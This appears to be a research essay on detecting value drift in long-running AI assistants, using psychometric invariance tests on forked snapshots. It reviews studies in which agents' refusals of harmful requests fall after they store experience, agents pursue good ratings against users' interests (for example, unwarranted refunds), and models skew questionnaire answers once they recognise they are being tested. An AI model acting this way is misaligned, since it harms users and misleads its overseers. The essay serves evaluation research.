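| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0% | 25.6% | 9.5% | 23.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.2% | 9.1% | 10.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.7% | 15.6% | 5.3% | 10.8% |

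*The malleable mind* (AIhub, 2026), a summary by the study's first author, opens by saying that Grok-4 was "trained" on conservative philosophy. But the researchers only put the texts in the context window, so the change would outlast the session only if an agent saved notes on its reading. They measured the models immediately after the reading and don't know how long the change lasts.

The percentages overstate how far the models moved in any one direction. GPT-5 initially gave the conservative answer to 21.6% of the statements. That share moved by 7.2 points after conservative texts and 1.4 points after progressive ones, although 13.5% of its answers changed. Many of the changes must have cancelled out, and some were probably noise. If a model supports a statement in 90% of draws, two draws will disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1) even if the model reads nothing between them. The better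 evidence that reading affected the answers is that the net shifts followed the politics of the texts.

To find out which parts of the texts changed the answers, the researchers removed the sentences closest in meaning to each survey topic. On a small set of ten topics, Grok-4 changed about 90% of its answers after reading full conservative texts, and still changed 90% after they removed the 200 most relevant sentences. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the removals had no consistent effect. Grok-4 therefore seems to have responded more to the general outlook of the texts than to particular arguments about topics such as gun control.

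An outlook that moves answers to many items in the same political direction produces the pattern expected from a change in the latent value. An even shift in the intercepts would look the same, and could occur if a model that has read a lot of conservative prose continues in that voice. The changes in actions favour a change in the latent value, because a model that only sounded different would probably not act differently. However, research changed only 1.7% of GPT-5's answers but 9.9% of its actions, so a company that relied on the questionnaire could have missed most of the change.

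Deliberate persuasion had larger effects. GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated positions after ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and potentially unsafe requests, and 72.7% when the other model used factual information to persuade it. In the persuasion tests that varied conversation length, stated positions changed within the first few rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation continued. An assistant that works with opinionated colleagues for months might therefore have a stable questionnaire score while its behavior is still changing.

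### The questionnaire as context

The questionnaire also adds to the context. If the company gives the assistant all 57 items of the PVQ-RR one after another in a single session, the first 56 are in the context when it answers the last. Contreras cites a 2024 study by Salecha and colleagues as evidence of a social desirability bias, a tendency to give answers that look good, which is stronger in more capable models. This bias could also grow as the items accumulate, because each one makes it more obvious that someone is testing the assistant's character.

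Suppose each earlier item raised the rating of a kind-sounding item by 0.01. Three caring items in positions 10, 30 and 50 would gain 0.09, 0.29 and 0.49, so the mean caring score would be 0.29 too high. If the order is the same in March and September, the error cancels out. If the company shuffles the items differently in September, the three intercepts change by different amounts, and a test of scalar invariance may fail even though the assistant hasn't changed. If the assistant has saved a note about the March test, it would recognise the questionnaire from the first item and lean towards good answers throughout, which would look like greater caring even if the order were fixed.

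A change of base model could also alter these biases. Meyer and colleagues found less response bias in proprietary models, which suggests that a better model would rate items more on their content. But this is an inference from comparing different models, and nobody has shown that the bias falls when one agent gets a better model. Social desirability bias may instead grow with capability. Meyer and colleagues' method would count it as part of the trait, so an upgrade might seem to make an assistant both less biased and kinder when it had only become better at recognising the approved answer. AIhub also reports that models with more capacity often changed their stance more after reading, but this too compares different models.

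### Stored experience

Stored experience can make an agent refuse fewer harmful requests. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had an agent built on Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-480B work through a set of software bugs three times and distil strategies from its attempts. They then put those strategies into its context and asked it to write harmful code. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% without the strategies to 54.4% with them, and the rate of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

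The agent had learned these strategies from ordinary programming, which makes the result hard to interpret. Avoiding harm may have become less important to the agent, which would be value drift. Or the notes may have made a request for malicious code look like just another programming task, so that the agent's response depended on diligence instead. In the factor model, this would be a change of structure, because the requests would have moved from one factor to another. Refusals rose to 66.9% when the researchers added an instruction to treat the notes as references and decide independently. This recovered a little over a quarter of the lost 45 points, so part of the drop came from how the agent used its notes, but the rest is unexplained.

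In a second experiment, the researchers wrote 40 cases for agents in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a short history of the agent's past actions and the feedback on them. None of the models acted unsafely without the histories, but with them, models such as GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly chose whatever had earned good feedback before, against the interests of the user or the business. In one case, a medical agent that had learned to reassure people suggested deep breathing to someone who had been shot.

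The researchers also followed a simulated customer service agent for 100 rounds, testing it on ten requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, between rounds 50 and 60 it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds bring high ratings. A value instrument that had a judge rate the agent's messages for kindness would probably have given the generous refunds higher marks, although the agent had only learned how to please the person rating it. Because the change was abrupt, a company that tested its agent once a month could see the score jump without warning.

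### Memories about the user

Most assistants store facts about the people they work for, and these facts can affect unrelated decisions. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) wrote 105 scenarios in which an agent chooses a software tool's settings for a professional task. The agent's memory contained five or six facts about the user's private life. In one scenario, the user likes to skim novels, and the agent must choose between a quick and a comprehensive check before merging a large product catalogue. The researchers counted how many critical settings changed for the worse compared with an agent that had no memories.

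When given memories of a relevant personal trait, such as impatience or thrift, the eight models degraded between 38% and 83% of the critical settings, compared with 5–12% when the memories were equally detailed but neutral. An automated process had rewritten each scenario up to four times to make the effect as large as possible, so these are worst-case figures, and ordinary memories would probably have less effect.

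One check tested whether the memories affected answers through words they shared with the settings, such as "quick", or through a general move towards haste. A shared word would affect only the matching setting, roughly as a change in one item's intercept affects only that item. A general move towards haste would affect every setting that trades speed against care, roughly as a change in the latent value would. The researchers gave each scenario the memories from a different one with the same trait but no shared key words. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 85% of the effect and GPT-5.4 kept 41%. So the effect in Gemini looks mostly general, while more than half of GPT-5.4's depended on the match between a memory and a particular task.

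A general effect supports calling the change value drift, but the values belong to the user. If the assistant's memory says that its main colleague dislikes rules and loves risk, the assistant might answer the conformity and security items of the PVQ-RR as that colleague would. The study also found that memory systems often drop the personal context from a note when they save it. A remark about skimming novels can be retrieved as a general instruction to be quick, which the assistant can no longer recognise as somebody else's preference. The company would have to decide whether to detect this kind of change or correct for it, since an assistant that adopts its user's priorities may be doing what some users want.

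### Life events

People's personalities change a little after events such as a new job or a divorce. In *Do AI Personas Grow?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same happens to characters that language models play. They created 100 personas and gave each a 44-item inventory of the Big Five traits, with a scale from 1 to 5. The persona then went through one of 11 life events, wrote a reflection on it and took the inventory again. The main study used 11 models.

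In a further test on eight models, trait scores changed by an average of 0.100–0.237 points after an event and reflection, compared with 0.025–0.080 when the persona simply took the inventory twice. The events had an effect, but it was generic, since traits that, based on human research, would not be expected to change after an event changed about as often as traits that would. In every model, retired personas became more conscientious on balance, whereas people tend to become less conscientious when they retire. The changes also varied much less between personas than they do between people.

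The inventory's reverse-keyed items make it possible to check for response bias. The researchers reverse-scored those items and, among the ratings that changed, calculated the share that moved in the more common direction. If only the trait had changed, the share would be close to 1. A pure tendency to give higher numbers would produce about 0.64, because 16 of the 44 items are reverse-keyed and would appear to move the other way. The averages for the 11 models ranged from 0.60 to 0.81. Those at the lower end are no higher than response bias alone would produce, while those at the upper end probably reflect some change in how the models portrayed the trait.

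Even real changes in the portrayal were only weakly related to decisions. When the personas also had to decide ten scenarios, the correlation between changes in trait scores and changes in choices was between 0.003 and 0.105. Most trait changes did last through three turns of unrelated conversation (63–85% kept their direction). The personas were characters, so the company can't assume that notes about a real reorganisation would affect its assistant in the same way. Changes of this size would also be hard to detect on the PVQ-RR. It has three items per value, so moving one answer by one step changes the score by 0.33, more than the average change in any of the eight models.

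The software around a model can affect its answers more than the event does. In *PTCBench*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a similar personality inventory to four models and two agent frameworks, which are programs that organise a model's work into steps. They told each system that it was in a certain place, such as a bar or an office, or had gone through an event, such as losing a job. When only the place changed, conscientiousness typically fell by about 2 points for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on its own, on a scale with a maximum of 60. With the AutoGen framework running on the same model, it fell by almost 20 in several places. A mention of a bar is unlikely to make a system that much less conscientious, so the framework probably changed how the model interpreted or answered the items. A company that moved its assistant to a new framework between March and September could therefore see a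 large response shift with the same base model and the same notes.

### Skills

Much less is known about how skills affect answers. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, tracked agents as they rewrote their own skills and memories over five simulated trading tasks in a row. They kept the base model and tools fixed, saved the skills and memories after every task, and tested each saved version on new tasks. They also compared the agents with versions that learned nothing and with the same agents when they couldn't use what they had learned.

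The agents improved unevenly. One method, SkillBoost, raised performance by 1.60 points on tasks similar to those the agent had practised, but by only 0.54 when conditions changed. Another, SkillOpt, gained 0.76 on similar tasks and lost 0.27 under changed conditions, and its results barely changed when the researchers switched off its skills. No method reliably learned to drop a rule that had stopped working. The study measured trading performance, not values, but an outdated rule could affect conduct too. If the assistant wrote a skill for chasing late invoices when its clients were large firms, it might later treat a struggling one-person business the same way, even if it rated caring at 6.

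Skills can thus change what an agent does without changing its questionnaire answers. Shao, Ren and colleagues studied this kind of change in conduct with tools that agents write for themselves. They gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks. The first task was harmless and could lead the agent to write a tool, and the second made careless use of that tool risky. On average, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of the cases. In a separate example, an agent wrote a tool that removed personal details such as names and phone numbers from customer records, then used it on medical records, where age and postcode can also identify a patient. The agent might well say that privacy matters to it, but it had decided what counts as private when it wrote the tool. In cases like this, the questionnaire may pass every invariance test while its scores predict the agent's behaviour less and less well.

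Even a reorganisation of the agent's work can look like a change in values. Shao, Ren and colleagues let a program optimise the steps by which an agent wrote code. The best version had the model write three independent answers and then chose among them. The agent's refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, although its model was the same. A selection step that prefers detailed answers could explain nearly all of this. If each draft refuses with probability 0.363 and the program picks a non-refusal whenever there is one, the agent refuses only when all three drafts do:

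$$0.363^3 \approx 0.048$$

That is close to the observed 5.6%, though the calculation assumes the model is equally likely to refuse every request. If this explanation is right, the model was as willing to refuse as before, and the new procedure discarded most of its refusals.

A skill could do the same to a value questionnaire. Suppose the assistant answers an item about caring with 4 or 5, each equally likely, and a new skill has it draft three answers and keep the most positive. It then answers 5 unless all three drafts are 4, so its expected rating rises from 4.5 to 4.875. In the factor model, the skill has raised the item's intercept without raising the latent value. None of the studies of skills gave the agent a value questionnaire before and after, so nobody knows how common such shifts are.

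### Reflection on goals

Some agents review their past work and write down what they have learned, and they could do the same with their goals. The assistant might conclude from several failed projects that caring for colleagues means warning them early and holding them to their deadlines, and save this as a principle. Its answer to an item about taking care of people might then depend less on how much it values their welfare and more on how much it values rules.

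Configural invariance would fail if the item had a loading of 0.8 on caring and 0 on conformity in March, but 0.3 on caring and 0.6 on conformity in September. With the September loadings, a 0.5 increase in caring would raise the rating by 0.15 instead of 0.4. A 0.5 increase in conformity would raise it by 0.3 even if caring had not changed.

The evidence for this hypothesis is indirect. A saved definition would be retrieved whenever the subject came up, and the memory systems that Dabas and colleagues tested tended to turn particular remarks into general instructions. However, Wang, Wang and colleagues compared personas that were only told about an event with personas that also reflected on it, and reflection made little consistent difference to how much scores changed. The average change rose from 0.126 to 0.157 with reflection in one model and fell from 0.123 to 0.100 in another. Those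 personas, though, wrote a single reflection, on an event rather than on what their values meant. A change in average scores also would not reveal a change of structure.

The effect of a redefinition in an assistant's notes may depend largely on whether the redefined words appear in the questionnaire items. The PVQ-RR items don't name the values, so an assistant that redefined "benevolence" might still rate "take care of people she is close to" exactly as before. If it redefined "taking care of people", that item would be the first to change in meaning.

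## How to test invariance across successive states of one agent

The company lacks a sample of respondents, but it can make one by copying its assistant. If it saves the assistant's state in March and again in September, it can start hundreds of forks from each snapshot, give them all the same questionnaire and run invariance tests on their answers. Psychometricians have long used such tests on people, and engineers routinely save and copy software. Putting the two together is a proposal, not an established practice. The steps would be:

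1. Save a snapshot of the assistant in March and another in September.
2. Start several hundred forks from each snapshot.
3. Vary the wording, the order of the answer options and some neutral context at random across the forks.
4. Ask every fork to rate items keyed in both directions.
5. Fit the factor model to each snapshot's forks.
6. Require equal loadings at the two snapshots, then equal thresholds, and then equal residual variances.
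7. If any of these requirements fails, find the items that changed.
8. Report only the comparisons that the result allows.

### Saving and copying the assistant

A snapshot should contain the assistant's memory files, skills, instructions, open context and settings. *Planarian* (2026) describes a program for running agents that has snapshot, rollback and fork as its basic operations. Its snapshots cover both local files and remote services. A company that rents its model can't save the weights, but it can request an exact dated version, as *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends.

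Saving and reloading could itself change the answers. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026) checked for this in robots whose actions depend on their history. A robot given back its own saved memory repeated its earlier actions exactly. An assistant that samples its answers won't repeat them exactly, but its average ratings should stay the same.

The company should question the March and September forks on the same days, in mixed order, so that any disturbance on the provider's side affects both. If the provider has changed the weights since March, the March snapshot now runs on the new weights, and the comparison covers only changes in memory, context and skills. To find out what the provider changed, the company can also question forks in March and compare their answers with answers from the same snapshot in September.

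The company deletes the forks once they have answered. The assistant in daily use never sees the questionnaire, so it has no old ratings to look up.

### Prompts and items

Each fork gets one of several wordings of the instructions, one order of the answer options, and a short conversation about something unrelated, such as booking a meeting room. None of these should affect how much the assistant prioritises caring, but they may affect its ratings. Contreras cites research in which paraphrasing the prompt could make a model return a nearly opposite profile. Setting the temperature to 0 would make answers more repeatable but no less dependent on phrasing.

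Both snapshots should receive the same combinations of wording, order and conversation. Each September fork then has a March counterpart that received the same prompt, so the measurement model can allow their residuals to covary, as it would for a person who answers twice.

Each item should go to a separate throwaway copy of the fork that has the fork's neutral conversation but none of its earlier answers. In a study by Salecha and colleagues that Contreras cites, models' answers moved towards the socially desirable end of a trait by up to 1.2 standard deviations as items accumulated. Contreras also cites refusal rates of about 30% on standard human questionnaires, so the company should compare refusals before it compares ratings. If September forks refuse the caring items more often, the forks that still answer may not be typical.

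*ValueFlow* (2026), which measures how a change in one agent's values spreads to others, uses ten yes-or-no questions per value, some framed positively and some negatively. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 10, and the researchers invert the scores for the negative questions. The PVQ-RR has no reverse-keyed items, so the company would have to write and check its own, perhaps three reversed portraits for each of the values that matter most to it.

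Meyer and colleagues' untested suggestion of reversing the answer scale for half the items would take less work but detect fewer response biases. It would separate caring from a preference for high numbers, but a fork that leans towards "like me", whatever number that option carries, would still look more caring.

### Fitting and constraining the model

With items keyed both ways, the factor model can include response bias as a second latent variable. For fork $i$ and item $j$, the unseen continuous response is

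$$x^*_{ij} = k_j\lambda_j\eta_i + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $k_j$ is +1 for forward-keyed items and −1 for reverse-keyed ones, $\eta_i$ is the fork's level of caring, and $b_i$ is its bias, which affects every item equally. Thresholds then divide the response into the six ratings. The analyst sets the March averages of caring and bias to 0 and estimates both for September. An instruction to sound upbeat would raise the average bias and leave caring where it was.

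Forks may never use some ratings. If none of them rates a caring item 1 or 2, the answers contain no information about the lowest thresholds. *Adaptation and Validation of the 14-Item Religious and Spiritual Struggles Scale*, which followed Russian Orthodox women over three waves, merged neighbouring categories when they had fewer than five answers per wave in at least two waves. The company would have to merge the same categories at both snapshots. If it merged ratings 1 to 4, its test would cover only the steps from 4 to 5 and from 5 to 6.

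After fitting the configural model, the company should test for equal loadings and then equal thresholds. With ordered ratings, according to *Measurement Invariance in Longitudinal Bifactor Models*, researchers must also establish equal residual variances before they compare latent averages or variances. The company needs all three kinds of equality before it can say that caring rose or fell between March and September, or that forks differ more in caring than they used to. If one item's thresholds changed, the company could free that item and use the others as anchors, which is partial invariance. If an item has moved to another factor, the company should report that and make no claim about average caring.

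### A false gain of 0.6

Suppose the caring items use a six-point scale with a midpoint of 3.5. In March the forks average 4.8 on the forward-keyed items and 2.4 on the reverse-keyed ones. In September they average 5.4 and 3.0. In Meyer and colleagues' method, the trait estimate is the midpoint plus half the difference between the two means, and the bias estimate is half their sum minus the midpoint.

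| | Forward mean | Reverse mean | Trait estimate | Bias estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 4.8 | 2.4 | 4.7 | 0.1 |
| September | 5.4 | 3.0 | 4.7 | 0.7 |
| September, if caring had really risen | 5.4 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 0.1 |

The assistant's caring has not changed, but its forks now give higher ratings regardless of what an item says. A company that used only forward-keyed items would have reported a 0.6 gain in caring.

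Centring would also have removed the false gain if the bias had raised all 57 ratings of the PVQ-RR by 0.6, because the overall average would have risen by the same amount. But if the bias had raised only the 15 items for benevolence and universalism, the overall average would have risen by only 0.6 × 15/57, or about 0.16, and centring would have left a false gain of about 0.44.

Reverse-keyed items can't separate caring from a wish to look good, and the scale's ceiling can also cause errors. If the March means had been 5.8 for forward items and 2.4 for reverse items, the trait estimate would have been 5.2. The same bias could then have raised the forward mean only to 6.0 while raising the reverse mean to 3.0. The trait estimate would have fallen to 5.0, and the company would have wrongly concluded that the agent cared less.

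### Which part of the assistant caused the change

The bias rose from 0.1 to 0.7, but the estimates don't show why. In a crossed ablation, the company starts forks from the September snapshot and restores the March versions of the agent's memory, context and skills in every combination, which makes eight groups. Here are invented bias estimates for four of the groups, all with the same context.

| | March skills | September skills |
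|---|---|---|
| March memory | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| September memory | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Undoing only the memory lowers the bias by 0.4, and undoing only the skills lowers it by 0.5. These add up to 0.9, but the bias rose by only 0.6 in total. The sum is too high because 0.3 of the rise appears only when the new memory and the new skills are both present, perhaps because the notes make cheerful drafts more likely and a skill picks the most cheerful draft. If the company had only removed one part at a time and added the results, it would have counted that 0.3 twice.

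Deleting the memory would also shorten the prompt, which might affect the answers. Dabas and colleagues avoided this by comparing personal memories with neutral ones of the same structure, length and level of detail. In *DriftGuard* (2026), a language model rewrites a single retrieved memory to remove a suspect instruction or association while keeping the harmless facts. The researchers then compare the agent's original continuation with a new one.

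The number of reruns grows with the number of notes. With 200 notes and 300 forks answering 57 items each, checking every note separately would take 3.42 million ratings. The company could instead neutralise half the notes, see whether the change disappears, and keep halving the suspect group. Eight rounds would be enough to find one responsible note among 200, though the search could fail if several notes acted together.

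Undoing a change to one part of an agent may not undo its effects on the other parts. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, changed an agent's description of itself from careful to decisive, let it build up memories, and then restored the original description. A judge model scored the decisiveness of the agent's answers on five difficult business tasks at 2.0 at the start, 7.0 with the new description and memories, and 5.4 after the restoration, so 68% of the change remained. If the company restored only the March instructions, it could underestimate how much the later instructions had mattered, because those later instructions had already shaped the notes.

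The experiment was small and used a single model family. While the agent built up its memories, simulated users kept rewarding speed and confidence. Those preferences might have entered its notes and made it more decisive even under the original description. Tallam did not test the original description with the same users, so the 68% can't all be attributed to the edited description.

### Planted changes and irrelevant memories

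Before the company relies on the test, it should check whether the test detects a value change the company has caused on purpose. *Human Values Matter* (2026) caused such changes by adding prompts that strengthened or weakened each of ten values in three models, and measured the effect with the 57-item questionnaire, averaging three runs. The researchers also scored how well the movement of related values matched Schwartz's theory. The models scored 0.47 to 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, which the researchers call high, although it leaves plenty of room for neighbouring values to move in unexpected ways.

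An instruction to care about people close to you almost repeats a PVQ-RR item, so it would raise that item's rating even if nothing else changed. It would be better to plant notes that describe times when the assistant put a colleague's welfare first and that avoid the questionnaire's wording. The test should then find a higher average for caring and unchanged thresholds. The company should also plant response shifts. An instruction to use high numbers freely should raise only the bias, and a note that "people close to you" means clients should appear as a change in the item that uses the phrase.

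Planting changes of several sizes would show how sensitive the test is. If it detects a planted rise of 0.4 in nearly every run but a rise of 0.1 in only one run in five, then finding no change in September rules out a large drift but is only weak evidence against a small one.

Test results should also not depend on irrelevant memory, such as notes about the office coffee machine, but such memory may still have some effect. Dabas and colleagues allowed for this by subtracting the share of settings that got worse with neutral memories from the share that got worse with personal ones. The company could do the same with its ratings.

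The company should also measure how often the test raises a false alarm. It can do this by repeatedly splitting the March forks into two random halves and running the full test on them. The test should find no difference between the halves, though at a 5% significance level about one split in 20 will show one by chance. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which compares simulated survey respondents with Lithuanian employees, uses a similar noise floor to interpret its results. It also deliberately includes a less well validated scale to check whether its statistics can tell weak scales from strong ones. The company could use the PVQ-RR's humility items the same way, and should doubt the test if it finds them as trustworthy as the caring items.

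### How many forks

Cipriani and colleagues cite guidelines that recommend ten respondents per item, or at least about 300 in total, for exploring the structure of a new questionnaire. For the 57-item PVQ-RR, ten per item would mean 570 forks from each snapshot, which many companies can afford. But the experimenter chooses the number of forks, and with enough of them any difference becomes statistically significant.

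Suppose an item's average rating rose by 0.02 for reasons unrelated to caring, and ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8. The company decided beforehand to tolerate a shift of up to 0.1. The table assumes all forks are independent and uses 90% intervals.

| Forks per snapshot | Standard error of the difference | Plausible range for the shift | Significantly different from 0? | Within the tolerance of 0.1? |
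|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.065 | −0.09 to 0.13 | No | Not established |
| 2,000 | 0.025 | −0.02 to 0.06 | No | Yes |
| 20,000 | 0.008 | 0.01 to 0.03 | Yes | Yes |

An ordinary significance test would pass the item with 300 forks and fail it with 20,000, although the shift is the same. An equivalence test passes the item only if the whole range of plausible shifts lies inside the tolerance. A small, uninformative sample therefore doesn't count as evidence of invariance, and the company has a reason to collect more data.

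Jiang, Mai and Yuan (2017), in *Advances in Measurement Invariance and Mean Comparison of Latent Variables*, apply the same idea to the chi-square tests. The usual null hypothesis is that the constraints hold, so a non-significant result only means that the researcher failed to reject them. Their null hypothesis is that the misfit exceeds a tolerable size. The researcher sets that size using the RMSEA:

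$$\epsilon_0 = \frac{df \cdot \text{RMSEA}_0^2}{m} \qquad\qquad \delta_0 = (N-m)\,\epsilon_0$$

Here $m$ is the number of groups, $N$ is the total number of respondents, and $\delta_0$ is the average increase in chi-square, minus the added degrees of freedom, when the misfit is exactly at the limit. Suppose equal thresholds add four constraints, the company tolerates an RMSEA of 0.05, and it has 20,000 forks per snapshot. Then $\epsilon_0$ is 0.005 and $\delta_0$ is about 200. If the misfit were exactly at the limit, the increase in chi-square would average about 204 and fall below 160 only 5% of the time, so the company could claim equivalence for any increase below about 160. If the true misfit were an RMSEA of 0.02, the expected increase would be 36, which is far above the ordinary significance limit of 9.5 but far below 160.

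With 300 forks per snapshot, the same misfit would give an expected increase of about 4.5. That is not significant, but it is above the equivalence limit, which is now about 1.4, so the company couldn't claim invariance either.

Jiang and colleagues wrote an R package, equaltestMI, that does these calculations and reports the smallest tolerance at which a result would pass. They accept that any tolerance is somewhat arbitrary. Their method assumes normally distributed data. Forks that mostly answer 5 or 6 don't produce such data, so the exact limits would be unreliable for this questionnaire.

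Fit indices depend less on sample size than chi-square does, but they can mislead in other ways. *Anger and Anxiety as Sequential Predictors of Fatigue* surveyed 3,475 people twice. For the anger scale, constraining the loadings to be equal raised chi-square by 33.4 for three degrees of freedom, which is highly significant, but lowered CFI by only 0.001, and the researchers relied on the small change in CFI. However, the model already fit badly before they added any constraints, with a CFI of 0.854 and an RMSEA of 0.206, so the small change is weak evidence of invariance. Studies also use different limits for acceptable change. *Scale length does matter* gives 0.01 as the largest acceptable rise in RMSEA when researchers constrain the loadings, while the study of men on parole allowed 0.05.

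An effect size on the rating scale is easier to interpret. For each item, the analyst can calculate the expected rating at every level of caring under the March parameters and again under the September ones. The typical gap between the two, in standard deviations of the item, is

$$d_j = \frac{1}{s_j}\sqrt{\int \left[\hat{x}_{j,\text{Sept}}(\eta) - \hat{x}_{j,\text{March}}(\eta)\right]^2 f(\eta)\, d\eta}$$

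where $f(\eta)$ is the distribution of caring among the forks and $s_j$ is the item's standard deviation. If an item's intercept rises by 0.2 and its loading falls by 0.1, and caring has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, the typical gap is $\sqrt{0.04 + 0.01}$, or about 0.22 rating points. With a standard deviation of 0.8, $d_j$ is 0.28. The company should also work out the effect on the score it reports. An average shift of 0.3 in one of three caring items moves the caring score by 0.1, and shifts in opposite directions may cancel out.

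The 20,000 forks are not 20,000 independent respondents. Ratings from the same fork are correlated, so the company should resample whole forks when it calculates confidence intervals, as Wang and colleagues did with whole personas in their study of life events. Forks that share a wording are also correlated. If wordings shift the average by a standard deviation of 0.2 and the company uses five of them, the average for one snapshot has a standard error of at least 0.2/√5, or about 0.09, however many forks it starts. Using the same wordings at both snapshots cancels much of this error, but not the part that arises when a wording affects the September assistant differently. All the forks also come from one assistant with one history, so the test can show that this assistant changed, but not that six months of office work generally changes assistants in this way.

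### Other ways to find the change

Differential item functioning (DIF) occurs when people with the same latent value answer an item differently because of their group. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, looked for DIF in maths and knowledge tests given to about 100 language models in several languages. To put all languages on one scale, they used as anchors the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages. They then measured how far each remaining item's difficulty had shifted relative to English, and limited the expected share of false positives among the flagged items to 5%. That correction matters for the company too, because testing 57 unchanged items separately at the 5% level would flag about three of them.

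For an agent, forks would replace models and snapshots would replace languages. The method directly identifies the items that changed, but choosing anchors because they look stable in the same data is partly circular. The method also needs many items. A quarter of a three-item scale is less than one item, so anchors would have to come from a longer caring scale.

Dhar and colleagues also estimated how sharply each item separates strong from weak models, the counterpart of a loading. In the maths test, the rankings of items on this measure had an agreement of only 0.185 between languages, compared with 0.526 for difficulty in the same model, where 1 means identical rankings. If the same holds for forks, the company's thresholds may be more stable than its loadings.

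Moderated nonlinear factor analysis doesn't require separate groups. It lets the parameters depend on a moderator, which can be continuous, such as the number of notes $n$ in the assistant's memory:

$$\tau_j(n) = \tau_{j0} + \tau_{j1}n \qquad \lambda_j(n) = \lambda_{j0} + \lambda_{j1}n \qquad \kappa(n) = \kappa_1 n$$

Here $\kappa$ is the average level of caring. *Registered Report*, which tests whether psychological scales work the same way across political ideologies, says that invariance holds if the moderator affects only the average and variance of the latent variable. If it affects the loadings or intercepts of some items, those items work differently. So a positive $\kappa_1$ with no change in loadings or intercepts would suggest that caring rises as memory grows. With 12 monthly snapshots, the model needs one slope for each intercept, while a model that treats each snapshot as a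 separate group could need up to 11 additional intercepts per item.

*Anchor Detection Strategy in Moderated Non-Linear Factor Analysis for Differential Item Functioning* compares the approach with two older ones. One handles continuous moderators but assumes that the latent variable's variance is constant, and the other allows the variance to differ, but only between separate groups. *Longitudinal change in restricted and repetitive behaviors from 8-36 months* applied moderated non-linear factor analysis to a scale of repetitive behaviour in children. It estimated the parameters from 180 independent observations, with age as a moderator, and then used them to score the full sample. The researchers repeated the estimation on a second independent sample to check its stability. The company could easily do the same with fresh forks.

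An agent's notes, skills and elapsed months all increase together, so this method can't separate their effects without ablations. A straight line would also miss a sudden change, such as when the simulated customer service agent became much less safe after learning that refunds earn high ratings.

Latent Markov factor analysis suits sudden changes better. It assumes that the respondent moves between a few hidden states, each with its own loadings and intercepts, and it estimates which occasions belong to which state and how likely the respondent is to switch. The company wouldn't have to know when the change happened. If the company tested forks every day, the analysis might find one measurement model until 14 June and another afterwards, and the company could look up what it installed that week. But the method needs many occasions, and a state that lasted three days would provide too little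 data for a factor model. It also works best when states recur, and an assistant whose memory keeps growing may never return to an earlier one.

Jiang and colleagues describe another option for when intercepts differ, if the analyst can treat the ratings as continuous. Their projection method needs only equal loadings. It splits the item averages into a part that follows the loadings and a remainder specific to the items, and it defines the latent change as the change in the first part. Suppose three items have loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 1.0, and only the first item's average rises, by 0.4. A simplified version that weights the items equally would estimate that caring rose by (0.8 × 0.4)/(0.64 + 0.36 + 1.00), or 0.16. If the average rose only because the agent began to read the first item differently, this gain is false. To use the method, the company would have to accept its definition of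 latent change.

### Whether forks differ in values or only in prompts

A sceptic could object that the forks don't differ in their values, since they start with the same weights, memory and skills and differ only in wording, answer order and a chat about meeting rooms. The factor analysis would then describe how prompts move the ratings. Equal loadings in March and September would show that prompts still move the item ratings in the same proportions, which has little to do with what the agent cares about.

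If the forks differ only in these ways, the objection is right. Plisiecki and colleagues found that even when the same item appeared twice with the same prompt, models gave the same answer only 70.5% of the time, and the two sets of answers correlated at 0.55. The models' average answers to 35 items that appeared in more than one questionnaire correlated at 0.915 between administrations. Averaging removes much of the noise, but the 0.915 correlation concerns differences between 50 models, and some of those differences are probably response bias. Meyer and colleagues found that response bias is stable within a model, especially across similar questionnaires, so a reproducible score does not necessarily measure a value.

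To get real variation, the company would have to give the forks different experiences as well as different prompts. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose sandboxes in which evaluators run a system through many possible histories before release. The same approach could give each fork its own simulated month of work. Some months would include colleagues in trouble and others would not, and forks of both snapshots would go through the same set of months. The company could then collect four kinds of evidence against the objection.

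The simplest check is whether a fork's score stays similar when the wording changes. If every fork answers under two wordings, the covariance across forks between the two caring scores estimates the variance due to differences between forks. If the total variance in scores is 0.20 and this covariance is 0.05, only a quarter of the variance comes from differences between forks, and the rest comes from wording and noise. A covariance near zero would confirm the objection.

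The difference should also last. Wang and colleagues measured their personas again after unrelated conversation. The company could go further by retesting its forks in a new session, when the simulated month is no longer in context and only the saved notes remain. If the difference disappears at that point, it was an effect of the conversation.

If planted notes about helping colleagues raise scores on the caring items in the same proportions as natural differences between forks do, both probably act on the same latent variable. When a model's weights are public, researchers can also examine its internal activity. Dabas and colleagues found that biased memories pushed the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B in the same direction as explicit instructions to behave in that biased way. This suggests that a memory can have the same kind of internal effect as an instruction, though nobody has shown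 this for ratings of values.

The most convincing evidence would be that forks with higher caring scores treat an upset client better, as judged by people who don't know the scores, in a task that shares no wording with the questionnaire. Existing results give little reason to expect this, since changes in the personas' trait scores barely predicted changes in their choices. If the company's forks failed this check too, the company would have no grounds for calling the latent variable "caring". It could still compare the forks' average ratings under the same prompts in March and September, as a record of how the assistant answers.
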